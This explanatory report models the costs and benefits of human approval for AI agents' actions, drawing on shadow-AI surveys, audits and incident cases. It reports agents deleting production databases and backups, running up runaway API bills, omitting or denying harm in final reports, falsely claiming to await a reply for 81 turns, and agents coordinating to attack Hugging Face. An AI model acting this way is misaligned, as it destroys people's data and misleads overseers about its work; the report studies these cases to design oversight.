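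The deaths on the road would also have been much harder to connect to the rule. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* quotes an editorial by David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University, who wrote that the photo of an infant killed in a car "will not haunt anybody in the world of aviation safety". A company's security team is in a similar position when damage happens in a tool it does not run, and the team's own incident count goes down.

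### Break-even diversion for a company

A company can do the same calculation for approval prompts. Let *L* be the expected loss from a given amount of work in approved tools with no check, and *U* the expected loss from the same work in unmonitored tools. Let *c* be the catch rate (earlier formulas used *c* for the cost of a check). If a share *s* of the work moves to unmonitored tools, the total loss is

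$$sU + (1-s)(1-c)L$$

Without the check, the total loss is *L*. The two are equal when

$$s = \frac{cL}{U-(1-c)L}$$

This is the break-even diversion, the share of work that must move to unmonitored tools before the check stops reducing total harm. The numerator is the harm the check prevents if no work moves. The denominator is how much more harm occurs if all the work moves than if it all stays under the check.

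At the invented company, 10,000 unchecked actions cause an expected loss of $20,000. The company assumes that the same actions would cause $40,000 of damage in unmonitored tools, which lack its backups and access limits. When people must approve every action, the catch rate is 14% and the break-even diversion is $2,800 ÷ $22,800, or 12.3%. Under the selective policy, the catch rate is 40% and the break-even diversion is $8,000 ÷ $28,000, or 28.6%.

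Harm in unmonitored tools costs $40,000 a month under the first policy, where 10% of the work moves to them, and $8,000 a month under the second, where 2% does. Requiring approval for everything still reduces total harm, but only slightly. If another 2.3% of the work moved, total harm would be as high as with no approval at all.

The value of *U* is a guess, and the result depends on it.

| Loss per 10,000 actions in unmonitored tools | Break-even diversion, approve everything | Break-even diversion, approve the riskiest 5% |
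|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| $30,000 | 21.9% | 44.4% |
| $40,000 | 12.3% | 28.6% |
| $60,000 | 6.5% | 16.7% |
| $100,000 | 3.4% | 9.1% |

In the first row, unmonitored tools are no more dangerous than approved tools without a check, so work that moves loses the benefit of the check but cannot raise total harm above its level with no check. If 10% of the work moves, approving everything increases total harm once *U* is above $45,200, only slightly more than the company assumed. With 2% moving, the selective policy would do so only if *U* were above $412,000.

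Little evidence exists to replace the guess. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 IBM study in which organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per data breach. But these organisations may also have weaker security in other ways, and the cost of a breach doesn't measure how much harm a given amount of work causes.

The formula also assumes that the work that moves is as risky as the work that stays. Under the selective policy, only the riskiest 5% of actions need approval, so people have the most reason to move those. Suppose the 2,000 actions that move each month all come from the riskiest 5,000, which include eight of the ten harmful actions. About 3.2 harmful actions then take place in unmonitored tools and cause $128,000 of damage. Reviewers miss half of the 4.8 they still see, and the two outside the riskiest group go through as before, which adds $88,000.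 The total is $216,000, more than the $200,000 with no approval. The actual total is unlikely to be that high, because people move whole tasks and most steps in a task are harmless. Still, the company needs to know which work moves as well as how much.

### Prompts that users switch off

People can also stay in the approved tool and switch off its prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

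These figures overstate how much people evade their employers' checks. Many Claude Code users have no employer's policy to break, and a standing rule that allows a harmless command is a sensible way to avoid pointless prompts. The figures also don't show why people switched the prompts off.

Work done without prompts in an approved tool is usually less dangerous than work in an unmonitored one, because the company can still log it and limit what the agent can reach. Its expected loss is closer to *L* than to *U*, so the company should count it as a reduction in the catch rate and leave it out of *s*. If people switched off the prompts for a quarter of the work under the selective policy, the catch rate would fall from 40% to 30%, and the break-even diversion would fall from 28.6% to 23.1%.

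### What surveys of shadow AI measure

Surveys find that many people use AI tools their employers have not approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use unapproved tools.

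None of these percentages can be used as *s* in the formula, because they are shares of people and *s* is a share of work. Suppose half of a company's staff use unmonitored tools, each for 4% of their AI work, and a quarter of that use is due to slow approvals. Strictness then diverts 0.5% of the company's AI work, although a survey would report that 50% of staff use shadow AI.

Many people use their own AI tools because their employer offers none, rather than to avoid approval prompts. Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations and found that 22% of those who used AI had no AI tools from their employer, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees in which 52% said their employer supplied no AI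 tools or only free public ones, and 76% used tools they had found themselves. An MIT project found that only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI models, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal tools for work (Fortune, 2025). If both figures describe the same companies, at least half had staff using personal tools with no official subscription.

There is less evidence about the effect of strictness. Merge, a software vendor, surveyed 1,500 US employees for *The 2026 state of enterprise AI governance* (2026), and 28% said that IT's approval process was so slow that they skipped asking for permission. This is closer to what a company needs to know, but it concerns permission to use a tool, not prompts to approve single actions. In the same survey, 73% said their company had no formal, enforced policy on AI access, so strict enforcement cannot explain most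 of the unapproved use.

Another vendor's survey shows how much the wording matters. BlackFog, which sells security software, surveyed 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States, and 49% said they used unapproved tools, according to IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). 63% found it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when the company offered no approved option, and 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risks if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Only the question about speed and deadlines relates to slow checks, and both questions ask for an opinion instead of what the person last did.

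These surveys cover chatbots as well as agents. An employee who pastes payroll data into a chatbot may leak it, but the chatbot cannot delete a database. BlackFog's finding that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without approval is more worrying, because a connected tool may be able to act on those systems.

Interviews give a clearer picture of why people break a strict rule, but not of how many do. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies that banned generative AI entirely. Three kept using it in secret. For them, giving up AI could mean working more slowly than sighted colleagues, and one described having to hide it or "risk lower productivity and being slower". Strict rules may drive the people who gain most from AI to unmonitored tools first. If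 those people also do the most work with AI, the share of AI work that moves will be larger than the share of people who move.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until late April and gave researchers a natural experiment in what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool.

While the ban was still in force, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian software developers had fallen by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. They measured output narrowly, by counting releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. On an average day, about 2.4% of developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile published a release, and the ban reduced this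 by 1.2 percentage points. These developers' total activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

The same economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a larger sample of more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and broader measures of output. They found no systematic fall in the overall output of experienced developers, although these developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. In the first two business days of the ban, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these developers down, or that ChatGPT had been distracting them. We can infer little from either explanation about the far more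 capable agents of 2026.

The later paper also found what it calls tentative evidence that people got round the ban. Italian searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions jumped on the first working day, and the number of people using one such tool was about 9% higher over the week than the economists would have expected. These data cover the whole country, so they don't show whether any of these people were developers.

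If experienced developers got round the ban, their steady output does not show that they could manage without ChatGPT. They could also have switched to other AI tools that remained legal, such as GitHub Copilot. A company therefore can't use either paper to predict how much work its prompts will push into unmonitored tools, and it should not quote the 50% figure as the effect of a strict policy.

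### Measuring diversion inside a company

An anonymous survey should ask about recent behaviour and the reasons for it, for example "What share of your AI work last week did you do with tools the company does not monitor, and why?" Newman and colleagues warned against asking parents whether they would drive if they had to buy a ticket, because the answers might not match what the parents would do. The survey should list having no approved tool, having one that could not do the job, waiting too long for approval and expecting a refusal as separate reasons, because only the last two are due to strictness.

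Staff may not believe that a survey is anonymous. A technique called randomised response protects them even if it is not. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any one "yes" means. But if *t* is the true share of people who use unmonitored tools and *y* is the share who answer "yes", then

$$y = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad t = 2y - 1$$

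If 60% answer "yes", the true share is about 20%. The disadvantage is a less precise estimate. With 400 people, it is accurate only to within about ten percentage points.

Network and device records show use that people might not admit to. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents software for detecting unapproved agents on company computers. Such records miss personal devices, so they give only a minimum estimate of use. Expense claims can reveal paid subscriptions but miss even more use, since 58% of the people who used unapproved tools in BlackFog's survey relied on free versions.

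To find out how much of this use is due to strictness, the company has to see what happens when a rule changes. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon did this for air travel in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (2007). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US airports began screening all checked baggage, which took passengers extra time. The airports started on different dates, so the researchers could compare those that had started with those that had not. They also looked at passengers who were only changing planes and didn't have to go through the new screening.

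Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys at an airport by about 6%, but had no effect on the number changing planes there. On trips of less than 500 miles from the fifty busiest airports, the fall was about 16%. Driving is most practical on short trips, so many of the passengers who stopped flying probably drove. The researchers roughly estimated that this led to 129 more road deaths in the last quarter of 2002. The estimate is probably too high, because they applied the 6% fall to the whole quarter's passengers, even though more than 150 airports had not started screening baggage by mid-November.

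A company can copy this design by introducing a new approval prompt in a few randomly chosen teams first. Any fall in those teams' agent work in approved tools, relative to other teams, is an upper limit on diversion, because people will have abandoned some of the work or done it by hand. The company can also compare kinds of work, as the researchers did with short and long trips. People can easily draft text in an outside tool, but they usually need the company's own systems to update a database. If drafting falls by 12% and database work by 4%, a move to unmonitored tools probably explains much of the difference.

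Testing prompts one at a time is better than assuming a single diversion rate for a strict policy. Blalock and colleagues found that the government's takeover of passenger screening, at around the same time, had little effect on passenger numbers. The company can also relax a rule and see whether work comes back, but this may understate the original diversion because people who have got used to another tool may stay with it.

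### Reducing diversion without relaxing checks

A company that finds a lot of diversion could keep the check and either enforce its rules better or offer an approved tool good enough that people have little reason to switch to an unmonitored one.

Suppose the invented company approves everything and uses enforcement to halve diversion from 10% to 5%. Each month, 5,000 actions return to its approved tools, and the expected loss from them falls from $20,000 to $8,600, a saving of $11,400. If the company adds enough reviewers to keep each stop at two minutes, the extra prompts cost about $4,400, so it could spend up to $7,000 a month on enforcement. If it adds no reviewers, longer queues would raise the cost of the extra prompts to about $16,600, which is more than the $11,400 saved.

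Rules alone do not stop people, as the 44% who admitted to breaking them show, and managers may not want to enforce them. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. In another survey, reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of employees who used shadow AI said their direct managers knew. Enforcement can also make diversion harder to see. If a company blocks outside tools on its own network, its records will show less unapproved use even if people have only moved to their own devices, so it should repeat its anonymous survey after any crackdown.

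Providing better approved tools addresses the reason people turn to unmonitored ones, and the consultancy Gartner recommends it, according to Dynamic Business. But buying a subscription is not enough. In the Journal of Accountancy's survey, 52% of employees said they had approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI, but only 22% rely entirely on their employer's tools.

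Air safety has similar examples. The FAA's 1995 analysis found that letting families put an infant in an empty seat beside them for free would work far better than making them buy a ticket. Infants would get the same protection, and families would have no new reason to drive. By 2011, though, aircraft were 83% full on average, so the FAA expected most families to have to pay. By the end of 2003, seven airports had installed machines that screened checked bags after passengers handed them over, so passengers no longer had to wait while their bags were screened.

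Automated checks on AI agents could have the same advantage. At Gusto, which switched to Anthropic's version, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic does not say how often engineers bypassed the prompts before the switch or bypass the checks now. A company that makes the same switch should count both.

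## Estimating the errors that oversight prevents

The harm that an oversight policy prevents is

$$\text{harm prevented} = N \times p \times h \times L$$

where *N* is the number of actions that agents propose, *p* is the base rate, *h* is the catch rate and *L* is the average loss from a harmful action that goes through. If the invented company approved everything and no work moved to unmonitored tools, this would come to 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.14 × $20,000, or $28,000 a month. The terms multiply, so a company that finds only half of its harmful actions will think its checks are worth half as much as they are.

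*N* comes from the log. The other three terms are harder to estimate, and a company's own incident reports are a bad source for all three.

### Auditing a random sample

Organisations miss a lot of harm even when they have systems for recording it. The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, showed this in hospitals through its own review of medical records. *Adverse Events in Hospitals* examined the records of 770 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found that a quarter had suffered harm.

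HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives the main result, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds details. Of the 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and HHS OIG could not determine whether another 16% had been recorded. The true number of events was therefore two to three times the recorded number. Staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that they were required to report to outside authorities.

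A company can audit its agents in the same way, but harmful actions are much rarer than harm to hospital patients. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, an audit of 500 random actions a month would find one every 20 months on average. It is more practical to have software screen every completed action, then have people examine everything it flags and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 of the invented company's 100,000 actions, and six turn out to be harmful. People also examine 2,000 of the other 99,000 and find no harmful ones. By the 3/*n* rule, those 99,000 could still include about 150 harmful actions. To narrow the estimate, the company can run the software on harmful actions it already knows about. If the software flags 60% of them, the best estimate is 6 ÷ 0.6, or ten harmful actions a month. The true number may be higher, because new kinds of harm are probably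 harder to detect than familiar ones.

Auditors should inspect the files, databases and payments themselves instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt publicly reported agent incidents offline and ran current models through them. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

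Auditors should also follow whole tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs, using an AI model as the annotator, and found that the typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In another run, an agent had to ask a colleague a question. It renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An auditor who sampled one of those turns would have found nothing wrong.

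### What public incident lists can't show

Lists of reported incidents can't be used to calculate a base rate, because nobody knows how many harmless actions agents took over the same period. The counts also vary from list to list. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker. Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*.

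The number of incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for rebuilding rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. The use of agents also grew, so this rise does not show that a typical action became more dangerous. Old incidents may also be poor evidence of how new models behave. None of the five current models they tested repeated a reported $441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet, although an older and much smaller model did.

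People also disagree about whether an incident was the agent's fault. Amazon blamed a December 2025 disruption of one of its cloud services on an employee's error in setting access permissions, not on AI. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Both accounts could be true. A company estimating what oversight prevents should count any incident that a check on the agent's action could have stopped, whoever was to blame.

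### Reviewers who disagree about risk

An audit's result also depends on who does the audit. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same written criteria to decide which of an agent's 56 actions called for intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. A company relying on only one of them would have estimated the share of problem actions at 14%, 11% or 27%, depending on the person, and a larger sample would not have removed the difference.

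For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer science students whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse in each of 156 short scenarios. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, about half. They disagreed in particular about actions the user had not requested. In scenarios written to test this, 81% of their votes favoured acting when the user had asked for the action, compared with 53% when the user had asked for something narrower.

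People agree more when the question is clearer. The three annotators for *AURA-Eval* (2026) went through the definitions together first, then judged only whether each action was safe. All three agreed on 70 of 84 actions. The researchers had removed a few ambiguous samples, which probably raised agreement.

A company should therefore ask its auditors whether specific things happened, such as lost data, unauthorised payments or leaked files, rather than whether an action seemed risky. Two people should grade each case independently. If they still disagree, the company should run its calculation once with each base rate.

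### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared harm in real Claude Code sessions that used manual approval with harm in sessions that used automated checks. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 or higher counted as serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks.

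These percentages are not base rates, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. The safety system picked them out because something about them looked suspicious. The percentages also do not show which kind of session was more dangerous overall, since that depends on how often the system flagged each kind. Invented numbers show how the comparison could mislead:

| | Manual approval | Automated checks |
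|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here the automated checks look better on Anthropic's measure, although more of their sessions ended in serious harm. This could happen only if the system flagged sessions with automated checks more than 2.6 times as often as the others. That is possible, because an attempt that the automated check blocks might set off a flag without doing any harm. Anthropic does not give the flag rates.

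The two groups may also have differed. People may have kept manual approval because they worked on production systems, where mistakes do more damage. The comparison is some evidence for automated checks, especially alongside the experiment in which testers missed most dangerous commands. But a company should not multiply its own number of sessions by either percentage.

### Grading severity by reversibility and reach

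Anthropic's severity scale is more widely useful than the comparison. It grades harm by whether anyone can undo it and how far it reaches. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A company can sort the harmful actions from its audits into a few such grades and estimate an average loss for each. At the invented company, the $20,000 average could break down as follows:

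| Severity | Share of harmful actions | Average loss | Share of total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: easy to undo, affects one person's work | 60% | $500 | 1.5% |
| Medium: costly to undo, or affects a team | 30% | $9,000 | 13.5% |
| High: affects production systems or customers | 10% | $170,000 | 85% |

A small audit will often miss the expensive cases. If the company finds five harmful actions, there is a 59% chance that none of them is in the top grade. It would then estimate the average loss at about $3,300 instead of $20,000.

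The breakdown by severity also matters for the catch rate, which the company can measure with planted tests. Suppose reviewers catch 14% of harmful actions overall. If they catch 15% of the low- and medium-severity actions but only 5% of the high-severity ones, they prevent 6.5% of the damage. If they instead catch 10% of the low- and medium-severity actions and 50% of the high-severity ones, they prevent 44%. The company should therefore plant tests of each severity. Its figures in this section assume the same catch rate for all severities.

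*L* should also include losses to other people. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. A company that audits only its own systems will miss the damage its agents do to the systems of customers or suppliers.

### Three incidents and what an approval would have done

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the production system behind his online course platform, DataTalks.Club, in February 2026. The agent was working on another of his websites with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure using a file that records what already exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so the agent began to build duplicates of everything. He noticed a long list of new resources and stopped the agent.

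While the agent was deleting the duplicates, he copied the old file across, and the agent started using it. The agent then wrote that it would delete everything Terraform had created, because that would be simpler. This seemed logical to him, so he let it. The command destroyed the real database and its automated backups. The platform was down for about 24 hours before Amazon's cloud support staff restored the data, and the faster support he had bought added about 10% to his cloud bill.

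A person saw this harmful action coming and allowed it, so he would probably have approved a prompt with the same wording. A prompt that listed what the command would delete might have prevented it, because a list had alerted him to the earlier mistake. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

Human approval would have had a better chance of preventing the error at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), founder Jeremy Crane calls for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete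 by itself, such as a text message.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so if Railway had asked a person whether to destroy the production database, that person would probably have refused. But a prompt in the coding tool might have shown only a line of code. Railway recovered the data and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. This delay gives people time to undo a deletion even if nobody noticed it at the time.

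The third case involved many small actions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays it from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial services company repeatedly tried to fix a corrupted record. It made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. Churchill mentions no human approval. Each request cost only about $3.33, so a reviewer would have had little reason to refuse any one. Approval prompts would have slowed the agent, and someone would probably have noticed the repetition, but a spending limit would have stopped it without requiring approval for each request.

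Wang and colleagues simulated an ideal reviewer, a user who approved only actions requested in the task. With this check, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of its 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Real reviewers get tired and misread prompts, so a company should treat the zero-harm result as an upper limit on what approval can prevent.

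### Benefits that a count of stopped actions leaves out

Oversight can also lower the base rate, because people may give an agent clearer instructions when a colleague will read its actions. A company that measures the base rate only while its checks are in place will not see this benefit. If approving everything also cut harmful proposals at the invented company by a tenth, damage in its approved tools would fall by another $15,500 a month.

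Reviewers also learn about an agent's faults. If they refuse three attempts to write to the wrong database, an engineer can remove the agent's access to it and prevent every later attempt. But this only helps if somebody acts on the refusals. HHS OIG found that hospitals had investigated few of the harm events they recorded, and that even fewer had led to improvements. The company should credit oversight with a fix only if oversight led to it and an audit of completed work would not have done so just as soon.

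Doing some of the work keeps people able to take over when an agent fails. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in. However, they also describe developers losing touch with the code they review, so answering approval prompts probably preserves little skill. Regularly doing the task by hand should preserve more. The company can measure the benefit by switching an agent off for a day and timing its staff as they do the work.

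Finally, human approval ensures that someone can answer for an agent's actions to the people they affect, although a named owner for each agent can do the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions concerns that accountability for AI actions is becoming harder to trace. Having someone to turn to matters to customers whether or not it saves the company money, so the company should list this benefit beside the financial estimate rather than invent a price for it.

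### The invented company's monitored harm

Monitored harm is the damage that agents do in the company's approved tools. It depends on what reviewers catch and on how much work stays in those tools.

| Each month | No approval | Approve everything | Approve the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in approved tools | 100,000 | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| Harmful actions proposed | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Harmful actions that reviewers stop | 0 | 1.26 | 3.92 |
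| Harmful actions carried out | 10 | 7.74 | 5.88 |
| Monitored harm at $20,000 each | $200,000 | $154,800 | $117,600 |

Requiring approval for everything cuts monitored harm by $45,200, but reviewers prevent only $25,200 of that. The other $20,000 disappears from the company's records because a tenth of the work has moved to unmonitored tools, where it may do more damage. Under the selective policy, monitored harm falls by $82,400, of which reviewers prevent $78,400. A security team that credited reviewers with the whole fall in incident costs would overstate the benefit of requiring approval for everything by about 80%, and the benefit of the selective policy by 5%.

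### A disaster too rare to show up in the record

The $20,000 average leaves out rare disasters, which can outweigh all the ordinary losses combined, as Vioxx did in the studies of drug approval. Suppose one harmful action in 1,000 costs the company $50 million, perhaps by leaking every customer's records. This adds $50 million ÷ 1,000, or $50,000, to the expected loss from each harmful action, raising it from $20,000 to $70,000. If reviewers catch these disasters as often as other harmful actions, the expected loss from disasters in approved tools is $500,000 a month when no actions need approval, $387,000 when every action does, and $294,000 under the selective policy.

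The company's own record can hardly confirm or rule out this risk. With no approval, its agents carry out about ten harmful actions a month, so a disaster would happen about once every eight years on average. The company would have a 97% chance of going three months without a disaster and an 89% chance of going a full year. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need 3,000 harmful actions without a disaster to show that fewer than one in 1,000 leads to a disaster. That would take 25 years, and the company will have replaced its agents many times by then.

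Other organisations' experience provides some evidence. Wang and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests began exchanging messages on a board that nobody had assigned to them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Someone reading a log full of deleted files and mistaken payments would not have learned from it that this could happen.

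Near misses are more common than disasters, so the company should grade each blocked action by the damage it would have done. Anthropic reports that its automated check stopped an internal agent from shutting down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Even one blocked action on that scale shows that the agent's permissions allow a very large loss.

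The company can also limit the worst loss without knowing how likely it is. If spending limits, narrower access and separate backups kept any single loss below $1 million, a disaster in one of every 1,000 harmful actions would add at most $1,000 to the expected loss per harmful action, instead of $50,000.

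## Weighing the two sides and choosing a level of oversight

By the rule from the first section, a check on one action is worth making if it can be expected to prevent more harm than it costs:

$$p \times h \times L > c$$

The invented company now has figures for the probability of harm (*p*), the catch rate (*h*), the loss (*L*) and the cost of a check (*c*).

| | Average action | Action in the riskiest 5% |
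|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 625 |
| Catch rate | 14% | 50% |
| Loss | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of a check | $0.28 | $16 |
| Cost of a check | $0.89 | $2 |

The company loses about 61 cents on an average check and gains $14 on a check of a risky action. The only costs included in these figures are review time and waiting. How much work goes untried or moves to unmonitored tools depends on the whole policy, so those costs appear only in the monthly totals below.

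Leaving out the catch rate can reverse the answer. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule for an agent deciding whether to ask a person, assuming that the person always gets the answer right. The agent should ask if its probability of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. With the invented company's figures for an average action, this threshold is 99.996%. An average action has a 99.99% chance of being harmless, so the agent would always ask. If reviewers catch only 14% of harmful actions (*h* = 0.14), the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*hL*), or about 99.97%, and the agent should go ahead.

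Without testing, a company can't assume that an agent will follow either version. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations, told them how accurate their predictions were likely to be, and let them act or ask. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when its accuracy was about 91%. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, a model should ask when its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time when it wasn't told how bad a mistake was compared with asking, and 87% of the time when it was told and reasoned for longer. Companies now use stronger models, but differences this large are a good reason to test an agent's threshold for asking before relying on it.

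Errors can also spread from one unchecked action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by letting the harm from each unchecked action rise with the share of actions that nobody checks. If *u* is the harm from an unchecked action when errors do not spread, and β measures how strongly they spread, the cheapest share to leave unchecked is

$$a^* = \frac{c-u}{2\beta u}$$

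when this lies between 0 and 1. If *u* is a third of the cost of a check and β is 1.25, the company should leave 80% of actions unchecked. For the invented company's average actions, reviewers can prevent only 28 cents of harm each, so spreading errors would have to more than double that before checking a random share of them was worthwhile.

### Different standards for different losses

Drug regulators also have to weigh two kinds of error. They usually set the bar in a clinical trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whether the disease is mild or deadly. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the bar that would minimise harm to patients for each of 25 leading causes of early death in the United States.

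They gave each error a cost per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which cost 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with their disease, which costs 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, where far more people live with the disease for years. They also counted the delay from a larger trial, because all patients have to wait longer for a drug that works. The best bar, measured in standard errors, is then

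$$z^* = \frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln r}{d}$$

where *d* is how far an effective drug should move the trial's result, and *r* is the cost of rejecting an effective drug divided by the cost of approving a useless one. If the two errors cost the same, *r* is 1 and the bar is halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, *r* is about 10 and *d* is about 2.8, so the bar falls to about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96.

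A useless drug for pancreatic cancer would then have a 27.9% chance of approval instead of 2.5%. For prostate cancer, the best figure is 1.2%, stricter than the conventional 2.5%. That single standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the published version of the paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that every drug's side effects cost the same and that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. If that chance were 60%, the figure for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%.

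A company makes the same mistake as the regulator if it requires approval above the same level of risk for every kind of action. Suppose a check costs $2 and reviewers catch half of harmful actions. The table uses the invented company's average loss at each severity.

| Severity of the possible harm | Average loss | Check if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | 1 in 125 |
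| Medium | $9,000 | 1 in 2,250 |
| High | $170,000 | 1 in 42,500 |

If the company used 1 in 2,250 for everything, its reviewers would waste time on file edits and miss some changes to production systems that they should have checked.

### The cheapest policy that meets a target

Some companies would rather set a reliability target than put a price on each error. Chatrath and colleagues built READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) for this purpose. The framework searches for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target, then tests that policy on new cases.

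They tried it on 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave its confidence in each answer. Answers below a chosen confidence went to a person, and the rest went through. If a share *e* of the answers goes to a person, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = (1-e)\,a + e\,a_h$$

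where *a* is the accuracy of the answers that go through and *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that the person gets right. Chatrath and colleagues used 375 cases to choose the confidence threshold and another 375 to test it. A policy passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval met the target.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the pair from the first section, were almost equally accurate without review (72.8% and 72.5%), but reaching a 76% target required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which answers were wrong, so its unreviewed answers were right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

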